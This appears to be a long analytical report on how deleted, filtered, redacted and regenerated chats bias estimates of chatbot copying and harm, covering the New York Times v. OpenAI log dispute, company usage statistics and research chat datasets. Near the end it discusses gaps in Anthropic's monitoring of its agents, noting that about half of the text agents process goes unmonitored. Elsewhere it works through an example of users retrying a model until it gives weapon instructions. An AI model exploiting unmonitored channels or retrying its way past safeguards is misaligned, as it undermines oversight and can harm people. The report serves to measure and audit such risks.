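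In a brief filed on May 23, OpenAI (2025) called this "pure speculation". It argued that the publishers had not identified one outside user who obtained a paywalled article through ChatGPT, let alone one who then deleted the chat. It also said their examples of regurgitation came from prompts written to provoke it, some of which threatened "thermonuclear war" or the life of a kitten. OpenAI cited a lawsuit against TikTok in which the judge refused to assume, without evidence, that deleted data differed from a retained sample.

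OpenAI stressed that people have harmless reasons for deleting chats, since they use ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans that they may not want stored. The Times itself became an OpenAI customer in June 2023, under an agreement that stopped OpenAI from retaining some of the newspaper's conversations.

Billions of retained chats give the publishers plenty of places to look for examples of copying. But an estimate of how common copying is can still be biased despite the size of the pool, as the estimates from the vaccine surveys were.

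The motive argument also has a weak point. Some users may delete chats to hide copying, but this lowers the estimate only if users overall delete relevant chats at a higher rate than other chats. Many users probably don't see reading a news article through a chatbot as something to hide. If users delete 2% of chats with news articles and 5% of other chats, mostly ones about health or money, the retained chats would slightly overstate how common news articles are.

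Under OpenAI's standard terms, nearly all API logs expire after 30 days. Business customers don't choose which logs to erase, so a customer with something to hide can't make the loss more selective. But once the logs have expired, nobody can estimate how often business customers received copied articles. ChatGPT chats are a poor substitute because businesses may use the models differently.

### How much a small deleted pool can matter

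OpenAI quoted an estimate from the publishers that only 0.006% of the chats might be relevant to their claims, and said even this was too high. When relevant chats are this rare, a small set of deleted chats can contain a large share of them.

Suppose that 0.006% of retained chats are relevant, that 5% of all chats are missing, and that the missing ones are relevant ten times as often. The true rate is then

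0.95 × 0.006% + 0.05 × 0.06% = 0.0087%

This is 45% higher than the rate in the retained pool. The missing 5% holds about a third of all relevant chats.

The result depends on both the share of chats missing and how much they differ:

| Rate in missing chats, compared with retained ones | True rate if 5% are missing | True rate if 20% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.0059% | 0.0054% |
| The same | 0.0060% | 0.0060% |
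| Twice | 0.0063% | 0.0072% |
| Ten times | 0.0087% | 0.0168% |

These rates are hypothetical because the real share of deleted chats is redacted in the court filings. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed "billions" of consumer chats, while OpenAI said it had stored more than 60 billion records. If two billion chats were deleted and 60 billion retained, the deleted chats would be about 3% of the total, so 5% is a reasonable figure for an example.

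The tenfold difference is harder to believe. About 34% of the relevant chats would have to have been temporary or deleted by users, compared with 5% of the others. That could happen if most people who got around a paywall worried about being caught, but nobody has shown that they did.

Even at 0.006%, 60 billion retained records would include 3.6 million relevant ones. If the retained records were 95% of the original total, the deleted pool in the example would have held another 1.9 million. From the same data, OpenAI can say that more than 99.99% of chats are irrelevant, and the publishers can say that OpenAI destroyed nearly two million relevant ones.

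### The test of deleted chats

In its May 23 brief, OpenAI offered to draw one anonymized random sample from the chats it normally retains and another from those chats combined with the ones it would normally have deleted. Experts for both sides could then compare the samples. The publishers rejected the offer, which also asked them to agree to end the preservation order.

At a hearing on May 27, Wang endorsed a comparison of the "hit rate in these two different pools of data". OpenAI set out the details on June 6 in *Proposed Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025):

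1. OpenAI would take chats by US users of ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro from April 14 to May 14, 2025, including the deleted and temporary chats it had preserved.
2. It would draw a "test sample" of five million rows at random from all of these chats.
3. It would draw a "control sample" of five million more from the chats that were neither temporary nor deleted by the user.
4. It would search the prompts in both samples for the publishers' names and web domains, and for the word "paywall".
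5. Both sides would compare the number of hits and tell the court whether they saw a material difference.

Almost all the chats from the proposed dates came before the May 13 order, so news of the order could hardly have changed what people typed or deleted. But the test would miss a user who heard about the lawsuit in early 2024 and immediately deleted their old chat history, which is close to the case Wang had described.

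The test sample also diluted any difference between deleted and retained chats by mixing the two. If 5% of chats had been deleted, about 95% of the test sample's rows would have come from the same kind of chats as the control sample. Suppose the search matched 0.006% of rows in the control sample, or 300 hits. If deleted chats had twice as many hits per row, the test sample would have about 315, and a gap of 15 could easily arise by chance. Deleted chats would need roughly four times the hit rate of retained ones for the gap to be statistically significant. If OpenAI had drawn five million rows only from deleted chats, even a doubling would have been obvious, with about 600 hits against 300.

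Hits may well have been more frequent, since people mention The New York Times for many reasons, and more hits would make the test more sensitive. But most of those hits would have nothing to do with copying. A prompt asking for help with a job application to The Times would count, but one that pasted a headline and asked for the rest of the article would count only if it included one of the search terms. Under the proposal, OpenAI would not have searched ChatGPT's answers.

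OpenAI's draft would have ended the preservation order if the publishers did not claim to have found a difference, or if the court rejected their claim. Because the test could miss a twofold difference, this rule would have favored OpenAI.

The parties later agreed on a version of the plan, and Wang approved it in August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). OpenAI was to sample certain chats marked for deletion, and the parties would then privately discuss what the results meant for the preservation order. The agreed method may have differed from the June draft.

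OpenAI then ran the test. *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case* (Whitford, 2025) reported on September 22 that the results were largely redacted and that the two sides were still in dispute. The publishers mention the test again in a 2026 filing, but the findings are redacted there too. The only known direct comparison of deleted and retained ChatGPT chats therefore provides no public evidence on whether deletion biases audits.

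### How the preservation order ended

While the parties were negotiating the test, OpenAI had asked Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang, to overturn the order. Stein refused on June 26, 2025. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

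That was enough to justify keeping the data, but Stein did not find that infringing chats were more common in the deleted pool.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreed order dated October 9, ended, as of September 26 and with some exceptions, OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. OpenAI agreed to continue preserving the data it had already set apart. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the agreement as a negotiated "sunset".

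The end of the order does not necessarily mean that the test found no difference. The publishers may have settled for other reasons, such as the cost of the dispute or the chance to concentrate on the retained chats. If OpenAI has kept the preserved chats as agreed, someone with access could still run a better comparison.

### The sample of 20 million chats

The parties had meanwhile been arguing over how many retained chats the publishers could examine. According to OpenAI's own timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion chats in May 2025. They later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step while reserving the right to ask for more.

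A sample of 20 million is large enough for chats that are merely relevant. At a rate of 0.006%, it would contain about 1,200 of them, with a sampling error of about 6% in either direction. A sample of 120 million would reduce the error to just over 2%. But both samples would come from the chats that OpenAI retains in the ordinary course of business, so neither would correct for the chats users had deleted.

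Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample by November 14, or within seven days of removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that "99.99%" of the chats had nothing to do with the case, but Wang rejected that description. Without the irrelevant chats, the sample could not have been used to estimate prevalence, just as the screenshots of Grok's antisemitic posts could not.

In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that Wang had given too little weight to the privacy of users who had no part in the lawsuit. Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. The judge reasoned that users had disclosed their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, which gave them a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had wiretapped. Stein also noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

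By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, on December 15, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. That is over a thousand for each of the roughly 15 million chats that Wang mentioned at a January hearing. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say many of their names and web domains are still blacked out, which makes it harder to search for copied articles. Redaction can therefore hide relevant material even in chats that OpenAI has retained.

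### Deleted, compressed and replaced chats

The publishers had accused OpenAI of failing to preserve its logs for some time, and Lidgett (2026), in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*, reported on the dispute in January. On July 9, 2026, they asked the court to punish the company. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in the case, make several allegations about the logs. If true, these would affect an estimate in different ways:

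| What the publishers allege | Likely effect on an estimate of copying |
|---|---|
| OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save | Bias, if those chats differed from the rest |
| It compressed tens of billions of chats, which made them unsearchable | None for a random sample, but a full search becomes expensive |
| It destroyed nearly all its API logs | No estimate for most API use |
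| It deleted over a million chats selected for the sample and replaced them with others | Bias, if the deleted chats differed from their replacements |
| It replaced another 731,402 chats because of a "processing error" | Bias, if the error affected some kinds of chats more often |

Compression is the least serious of these problems for an auditor because the chats still exist. OpenAI could draw its 20 million chats from compressed storage, although an engineer estimated that this would take considerable time and money.

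The replaced chats matter more, because replacing a missing chat with another random one restores the size of the sample but not the missing information. If people deleted the original chats because of what they contained, the sample is still biased, since the replacements come from chats that survived. The publishers say that 10% of the sample was deleted or replaced, though the two figures they give add up to at least about 1.7 million chats, or just under 9%.

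The publishers also argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching material from the web before answering. Those chats are particularly important because the fetched material may have included a news article. The public version of the motion blacks out the expert's figures and the explanation of the processing error, so outsiders can't check this claim.

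Much of the motion concerns what OpenAI told the court about its ability to search chats. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had no system for searching a large set of chats for specific content and would need to build one. The publishers say OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco contradicted this under oath in April 2026. According to them, OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023, plus another 10 million, for internal tests of regurgitation called Project Giraffe.

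OpenAI had described these collections as incomplete and unrepresentative. They contain no RAG chats, and a set compiled by mid-2023 can't represent later use. But the older collection could still be useful for studying deletion because it may include chats that users have since deleted. OpenAI's rules let it keep de-identified copies of deleted chats. Matching these copies to the retained logs would be difficult without the account details.

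The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose, but they ask to use the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT works, though not as a representative dataset. They also want a finding that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. This finding would be a penalty for losing evidence, so if the court granted it, an auditor should not treat it as a measurement of how often ChatGPT copies articles.

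OpenAI denies misconduct. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the disputed events routine in heavily contested lawsuits.

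Wang has not accepted every assurance from OpenAI. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge spoke of an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". Wang asked the parties to propose a schedule for more briefs after receiving the July motion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's timeline, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists no ruling on sanctions.

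### Twenty-four verbatim copies

OpenAI has continued to use the disputed sample in its defense. In a filing of October 23, 2026, it said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million chats. According to PayAuthors' summary of the filing, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI also said the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

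Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval from chance alone is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The rate is a fiftieth of the publishers' estimate for relevant chats, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. A chat can be relevant because ChatGPT summarized an article or used it as a source, without copying any passage word for word.

Even if selective deletion made the estimate too low, verbatim copying could still be rare. If 5% of chats were missing and contained verbatim copies at ten times the rate of the others, the true rate would be about 1.7 per million chats. For the true rate to reach one in a thousand, about 2% of the missing chats would need to contain a verbatim copy, which is more than 16,000 times the rate in the sample.

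The replaced chats could have an effect of similar size. If OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample, as the publishers claim, and the original chats contained verbatim copies ten times as often as the rest, the expert would have found about 46 copies in the intended sample instead of 24. A shortage of RAG chats could also have lowered the count. If all the copies came from RAG chats and the sample held only half as many of those chats as it should, the true rate would be twice the measured rate.

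These errors could add up, and even a few copies per million chats would mean a large total. Based on OpenAI's figure alone, 60 billion chats would contain about 72,000 copies, if the sample represents them. The dispute over deleted chats therefore matters more for estimating the number of copied articles than for determining whether copying is a typical use of ChatGPT.

The publishers' current request for a ruling without a trial covers only the training of the models, so the judge may decide it without settling how often ChatGPT copies articles in its answers. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo reported on November 2, 2026, that the parties were still waiting for that ruling and that the dispute now covered 10.8 million works.

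## Usage and safety statistics published by AI companies

The publishers needed a court order to see even a sample of ChatGPT's logs. Most other people who want to know how often chatbots cause harm depend on the companies' own figures. Before calculating a figure, a company's analysts decide which chats to count. They can't count chats that users have erased, and they also leave out many that still exist.

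### Which ChatGPT messages OpenAI counts

The best-known figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that OpenAI's economists published in September 2025 with the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. HBS AI Institute, a Harvard group Deming is associated with, gives about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. The difference is probably because the paper draws on more than one sample.

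OpenAI now updates the figures in a public dataset called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated on October 26, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex. For the method behind this version, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, refer readers to a separate data dictionary. For an earlier release, with data up to December 2025, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes these steps:

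1. OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations at random for each of 18 months, or 1.8 million in all.
2. An automated tool removed identifying details from the messages and separated them from users' accounts.
3. The language model gpt-5-mini assigned each message to preset categories. It could see up to ten earlier messages for context, with each message cut to 5,000 characters.
4. OpenAI added a little random noise to the published totals, so that nobody could work out whether a particular person's messages were included.

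The earlier Signals release gave every message the same chance of selection, while the 2025 paper sampled conversations evenly and took one message from each. A 200-message conversation therefore counts 100 times as much as a two-message one in Signals, but the two count equally in the paper. If people who rely on ChatGPT for emotional support tend to have long conversations, their messages will make up a larger share in Signals than in the paper, even if nobody's behavior has changed.

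The categories describe what users want, such as help with writing or technical problems, but not whether ChatGPT gave a harmful answer. At most, an auditor could use them to see how often people raise subjects on which a bad answer would be dangerous. Rare subjects are hard to measure, because one that occurs in 0.01% of messages would appear only about ten times in a month's sample, before OpenAI adds noise.

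OpenAI excluded four groups from this sample, as it had in the 2025 paper:

| Excluded from the sample | Possible connection with harm |
|---|---|
| Deleted conversations | Users may delete disturbing answers, but also harmless private ones |
| Users who opted out of model training | They may discuss more sensitive subjects than other users |
| Users who say they are under 18 | Some risks, such as emotional reliance, may depend on age |
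| Deactivated or banned accounts | OpenAI bans people for misuse |

Of these groups, only the deleted conversations are normally permanently lost. OpenAI still has the chats of people who opted out but doesn't count them.

Banned accounts have the clearest connection with harm. Suppose banned users sent 0.2% of all messages, and half of their messages were abusive, compared with 0.05% of everyone else's. The true prevalence of abuse would be about 0.15%, but a sample without banned users' messages would show 0.05%, so removing one message in 500 would hide two thirds of the abuse. As with Twitter's suspensions, some harmless messages also disappear, but here they are too few to offset the drop in measured abuse.

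The effect of training opt-outs is harder to predict because a lawyer might opt out to protect a client, while a fraudster might do so to avoid attention. OpenAI's notes don't give the share of messages each exclusion removes, so outsiders can't calculate a range for the error.

The 2025 study excluded minors, who are probably heavy users. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages, according to Harvard Gazette (2025), which also reports Deming's caveat about the exclusion. Teenagers who gave a false age remain in the sample. OpenAI describes the age rule in two ways. One passage limits the data to accounts with a declared age of at least 18, while another excludes only users who report being under 18. Accounts with no stated age would be excluded under the first rule but included under the second.

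OpenAI says it removed deleted conversations but doesn't mention temporary chats. Those are probably missing too, because they expire within 30 days and OpenAI doesn't use them for training.

Deletion could also create a false trend. If OpenAI drew the samples for all 18 months at the end of 2025, users had had well over a year to delete chats from July 2024 but only a few weeks to delete those from December 2025. Suppose 2% of messages in both months concerned suicide. If users had deleted 30% of those messages and 10% of the others from July 2024, the topic's share of the remaining messages would be 1.56%. If they had deleted only 5% and 2% from December 2025, it would be 1.94%. The topic's share would appear to have grown by about a quarter when it hadn't changed. Drawing each month's sample soon after the month ended would avoid most of this problem, but OpenAI doesn't state in its notes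 when it drew them.

### Psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional reliance

OpenAI published separate figures on people in distress in October 2025, in an announcement called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appear:

| Warning sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
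| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure given as a share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one given as a share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users when it announced the 2025 paper, so even 0.15% is about 1.05 million people a week. The figures count people who showed signs of distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. An audit of harmful answers would have to examine the replies too.

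OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it handled deleted or temporary chats. If its classifiers checked messages as users sent them, later deletions would not affect the figures. If OpenAI searched stored chats, deletion could make the figures in both columns of the table too low, though probably not equally. Someone who had five chats about suicide in a week and then deleted four would still count as one user, although most of the messages would be gone. The share of users falls only when people delete all their chats about suicide. If a quarter of the affected users had done so before the count, the true share would be 0.20% instead of 0.15%, or 350,000 more people a week.

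Classifier errors could be just as large. If the classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can greatly change the results. So if the figure later halved, it could be because fewer people were in distress, more of them had deleted their chats, or OpenAI had adjusted the classifier.

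The Signals data can't be used to check these rates. Even after the October 2026 update, OpenAI groups the messages by topic, task and type of user, with no separate categories for psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance.

### Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, to study user conversations. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open questions into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each cluster. Researchers see the descriptions and the number of conversations, but never the conversations themselves.

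In 2026, outside groups used the tool for the first time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group analyzed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), all the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, and none from team, enterprise or API customers. METR's sample, which came from the coding tool Claude Code, included only users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The appendix doesn't mention such a limit for the other two samples.

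It also does not say what happened to deleted chats, temporary chats or the chats of banned users. If the tool ran in June, many chats deleted in April would already have been gone under Anthropic's 30-day rule. The table compares what each company says about the chats behind its figures.

| Figures | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Banned accounts | Training opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Signals, data to December 2025 | Excluded | Not stated | Excluded | Excluded |
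| OpenAI's rates of distress, October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's pilot, ordinary Claude chats | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's pilot, Claude Code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded |

During the analysis, the tool also drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts to protect privacy, and merges some small clusters with others. This mostly affects rare subjects. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If those 25 conversations didn't meet the minimum size, the tool might drop them or merge them into a broader cluster with a harmless description.

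Anthropic's staff reviewed the clusters before sharing them. They redacted or removed clusters that accounted for 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. Anthropic says it shared most of the evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

The 4.28% figure is not the share of users who got around the safeguards, because the reviewers also looked for privacy problems and poor-quality results. When they withheld a cluster, every conversation in it counted toward the percentage, including any harmless ones Claude had grouped with the rest.

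The tool can also make harm look too common. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic instructs Claude not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive subjects when summarizing conversations, and to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior when naming them. These instructions help staff find misuse, but Anthropic acknowledges that they produce more false alarms. Ordinary legal guidance may end up in a cluster called "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, it will name a problem every time.

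For these reasons, Anthropic warns that cluster names "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". It recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, and clusters for finding out what each category contains. Multiple-choice questions avoid the arbitrary boundaries between clusters, but the answers still depend on Claude's judgment and on which chats were sampled.

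Missing chats matter more when the thing being measured is rare. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, and that election-related misuse remained rare. If 5% of all conversations that day were missing from the data, the true share of political ones would be between 9.5% (if none of the missing conversations were political) and 14.5% (if all were). But if misuse appeared in 0.01% of the remaining conversations, its true share could be anywhere from just under 0.01% to about 5%. The upper limit is implausible, but the misuse figure is reliable only if we assume that few of the missing conversations involved misuse, whereas the politics figure needs no such assumption.

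Deleted chats can bias studies of individual users in a different way. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with their use of AI, and found that how people approached AI tended to matter more than how much they used Claude. If researchers measure use from stored chats, someone who deletes many chats looks like a light user. If unhappy people delete more of their chats, a real connection between heavy use and low wellbeing would look weaker than it is.

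### Filtering by analysts

The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, tested how much a company's choice of chats can change the results. According to Guo's article *We still don't know how people are really using AI* in *MIT Technology Review*, the team combined seven existing datasets of chats from 2023 to 2025 that users had agreed to share. The datasets contained 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The conversations averaged 3.5 prompts each.

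The researchers found that Anthropic's filtering method would have dropped about 48% of the conversations in this collection, or nearly 11,800. The dropped conversations contained far more harassment and sexual content than the rest.

The 48% figure may not match the share of Claude's real traffic that Anthropic drops, because the Observatory's conversations come from volunteers and from many different chatbots. Anthropic says public datasets contain more casual use than Claude's own logs, so a filter that removes casual or sexual chats would probably remove a smaller share of ordinary Claude conversations. But people who share chats for research may hold back the most embarrassing ones, which would make the filter's effect look too small.

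Filtering can be reasonable. For example, a study of how people use AI at work doesn't need to include romantic role-play. But the resulting percentages are not shares of all chats, and the absence of a harm from the results is not evidence that it is rare.

The table compares the effect of a filter that drops 48% of chats with the effect of users deleting an assumed 5%.

| Harm in the missing chats, compared with the rest | Prevalence found after filtering out 48% | Prevalence found after users delete 5% |
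|---|---|---|
| Twice as common | 68% of the true figure | 95% of the true figure |
| Five times as common | 34% | 83% |
| Ten times as common | 19% | 69% |

If the chats dropped by a filter contain harm twice as often as the rest, deleted chats would have to contain it about 11 times as often to cause the same error. A filter as broad as this one therefore probably matters more than deletion by users. The filter would matter less if it dropped fewer chats, or if people deleted far more than 5% of theirs.

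But filtering is much easier to correct than deletion, because the company still has the conversations it left out. It could publish how many there were and how much harm a random sample of them contained. It can't do this for chats that users deleted months ago. Both can also affect the same statistic, and an auditor who obtained the unfiltered data would still be missing the deleted chats.

Outside researchers filter conversations too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. It excluded immediate refusals and any conversation tagged as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable, then drew a random sample of 100,000 from the rest. The paper discloses these rules, so readers can see that its results don't cover failures in sexual chats or in attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

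Company reports can also leave out a subject without giving a rule for excluding it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic never mention erotic or pornographic content. Its absence alone doesn't show that anyone removed it, since the companies' classifiers may have had no category for it or placed it under creative writing.

Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' reports. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is now at least a partial independent source on the subjects people discuss with ChatGPT. It analyzes 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of volunteers in the United States. The figures cover 65,689 adults, and health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. OpenAI did not choose these conversations,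 so a large gap between its figures and the panel's would be worth investigating. But people who volunteer their chats may differ from those who don't, and the language model that sorted the conversations read only what the users had written, so the panel's subject totals can't show how often ChatGPT's answers were harmful.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes safety conclusions that rest partly on monitoring its own models in use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low". An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, where AI agents do much of the work.

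In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they did not have the wider access to Anthropic that the company has since announced for evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

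Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They did not think the report was good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review gives an outside opinion of Anthropic's evidence, including the unpublished part, but without the logs METR could not draw its own sample of the models' outputs and count the problems the monitoring had missed. The review also did not test Anthropic's statistics on how customers use Claude.

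According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security findings, only about half of the text that agents process reaches Anthropic's monitor. If problems are more common in the unmonitored half, Anthropic will underestimate how often they occur. The post also says that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. A count of flags from that period would be too low even if nobody had deleted anything.

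## Regenerated answers and shared chats in research collections

Researchers without access to a company's logs often study public collections of chats, as the AI Observatory did. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) recorded conversations on free chatbot websites that the researchers ran. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected chats that people had made public through the chatbots' own sharing features.

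| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.04 million at first, later 4.7 million | 1 million | 142,808 |
| Period | April 2023 to July 2025 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Chatbots | Several OpenAI models | 25 models, mostly open ones | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |
| Basis for publication | Users agreed twice | Users accepted the terms of use | Users created a public link |

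A research collection of shared chats leaves out chats that nobody shared, and it can also leave out an earlier answer if the user asked for another one.

### How ChatGPT stores regenerated answers

ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree in which each message points to the one it follows, its "parent". Suppose a user asks a question, gets answer A, and regenerates it twice to get answers B and C. All three answers have the question as their parent, so the conversation has three branches. The screen shows one at a time. If the user goes back to B and asks a follow-up question, that question attaches to B, and no messages follow A or C.

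Users can request an account export of their ChatGPT history, and this file contains the tree. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes how researchers reduced each exported tree to a single thread. If the file named a "current node", they started there and followed the parents back to the first message. Otherwise, they started from the message furthest from the first. In the example, either rule would keep B and drop A and C.

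An auditor with the same file could still examine the other branches. But some participants in that study submitted Word or PDF copies of their chats, which probably contain only one branch. An export also cannot restore conversations that OpenAI has already erased.

### What the research collections keep

Zhao and colleagues describe WildChat's interface as a text field with a "Run" button and don't mention regeneration. Their server recorded every prompt with its answer and the conversation up to that point, and they later joined the records whose histories matched. They don't explain how they handled records with the same history but different answers, which a retry would produce.

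Any loss at this step was probably small. The server recorded 2,713,695 pairs of prompts and answers, and the first release has 2,639,415, or 2.7% fewer. At least part of the difference comes from 14,743 conversations that the team set aside for a benchmark.

Filtering removes more from the later release, WildChat-4.8M. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version has only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. An auditor who used it to estimate how often ChatGPT writes toxic text would mostly be counting cases the classifiers had missed.

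Zheng and colleagues say they published the text of LMSYS-Chat-1M without processing and deliberately left in repeated and low-quality chats. They don't mention regenerated answers. But *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that each of the dataset's 777,453 English conversations has exactly one answer per prompt. Replaced answers must therefore be missing from these conversations, unless the dataset stores them as separate conversations.

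Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of a script for cleaning the logs of Chatbot Arena, one of the websites behind the dataset. This copy keeps only the latest record for each conversation's identifier. If regenerating an answer left the identifier unchanged, the script would discard the record with the earlier answer. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they used the script.

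The script also drops records containing an error message that asked users to regenerate or refresh the page because of high traffic. Some people therefore had a reason to regenerate unrelated to what the chatbot wrote.

For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues opened each shared page in an automated browser and saved the prompts and answers in order. They wrote code to reveal some hidden content, such as Claude's "thinking" text, but don't mention alternative answers or say which branch of a regenerated conversation a shared page displays.

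Some answers in ShareGPT, an older collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, once began with a trace of regeneration, a counter such as "2 / 3" for the second of three versions. A cleaning script on Hugging Face deletes the counter as noise, so an auditor can no longer tell which answers had alternatives.

A company can keep answers that users have replaced by regenerating them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and artificial friends. Each conversation ends with a chatbot answer and a label showing whether the user asked to regenerate it.

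Chai also tested a system that wrote four answers, scored them with a second model and showed the user only the highest-scoring one. An auditor measuring prevalence among all outputs has to decide whether to count the three answers that the user never saw.

### Two examples with opposite biases

Suppose users make 1,000 requests and 20% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Users notice half of the 200 wrong answers and regenerate each of those once. Of the 100 new answers, 20 are wrong. If the log keeps only the final answers, it contains 120 wrong ones, or 12%. But the chatbot produced 1,100 answers, and 220 of them were wrong, so its true error rate is still 20%.

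In the second example, users want something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, and the model provides it on 10% of tries. Users try up to five times and stop as soon as they succeed. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of the final answers are harmful:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

For 1,000 requests, the model writes about 4,095 answers, of which 410 (10%) are harmful. The log keeps every harmful answer but loses about 3,095 harmless ones, so 41% of the answers in it are harmful. The retention rate, as defined in the first section, is 100% for harmful answers and 24% for all answers. In the first example, it was 55% for wrong answers and 91% for all answers.

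Whether 12% or 41% is a mistake depends on the question. The table also includes a per-user calculation, which assumes that each person makes three unrelated requests.

| Question | Wrong answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all outputs are wrong or harmful? | 20% | 10% |
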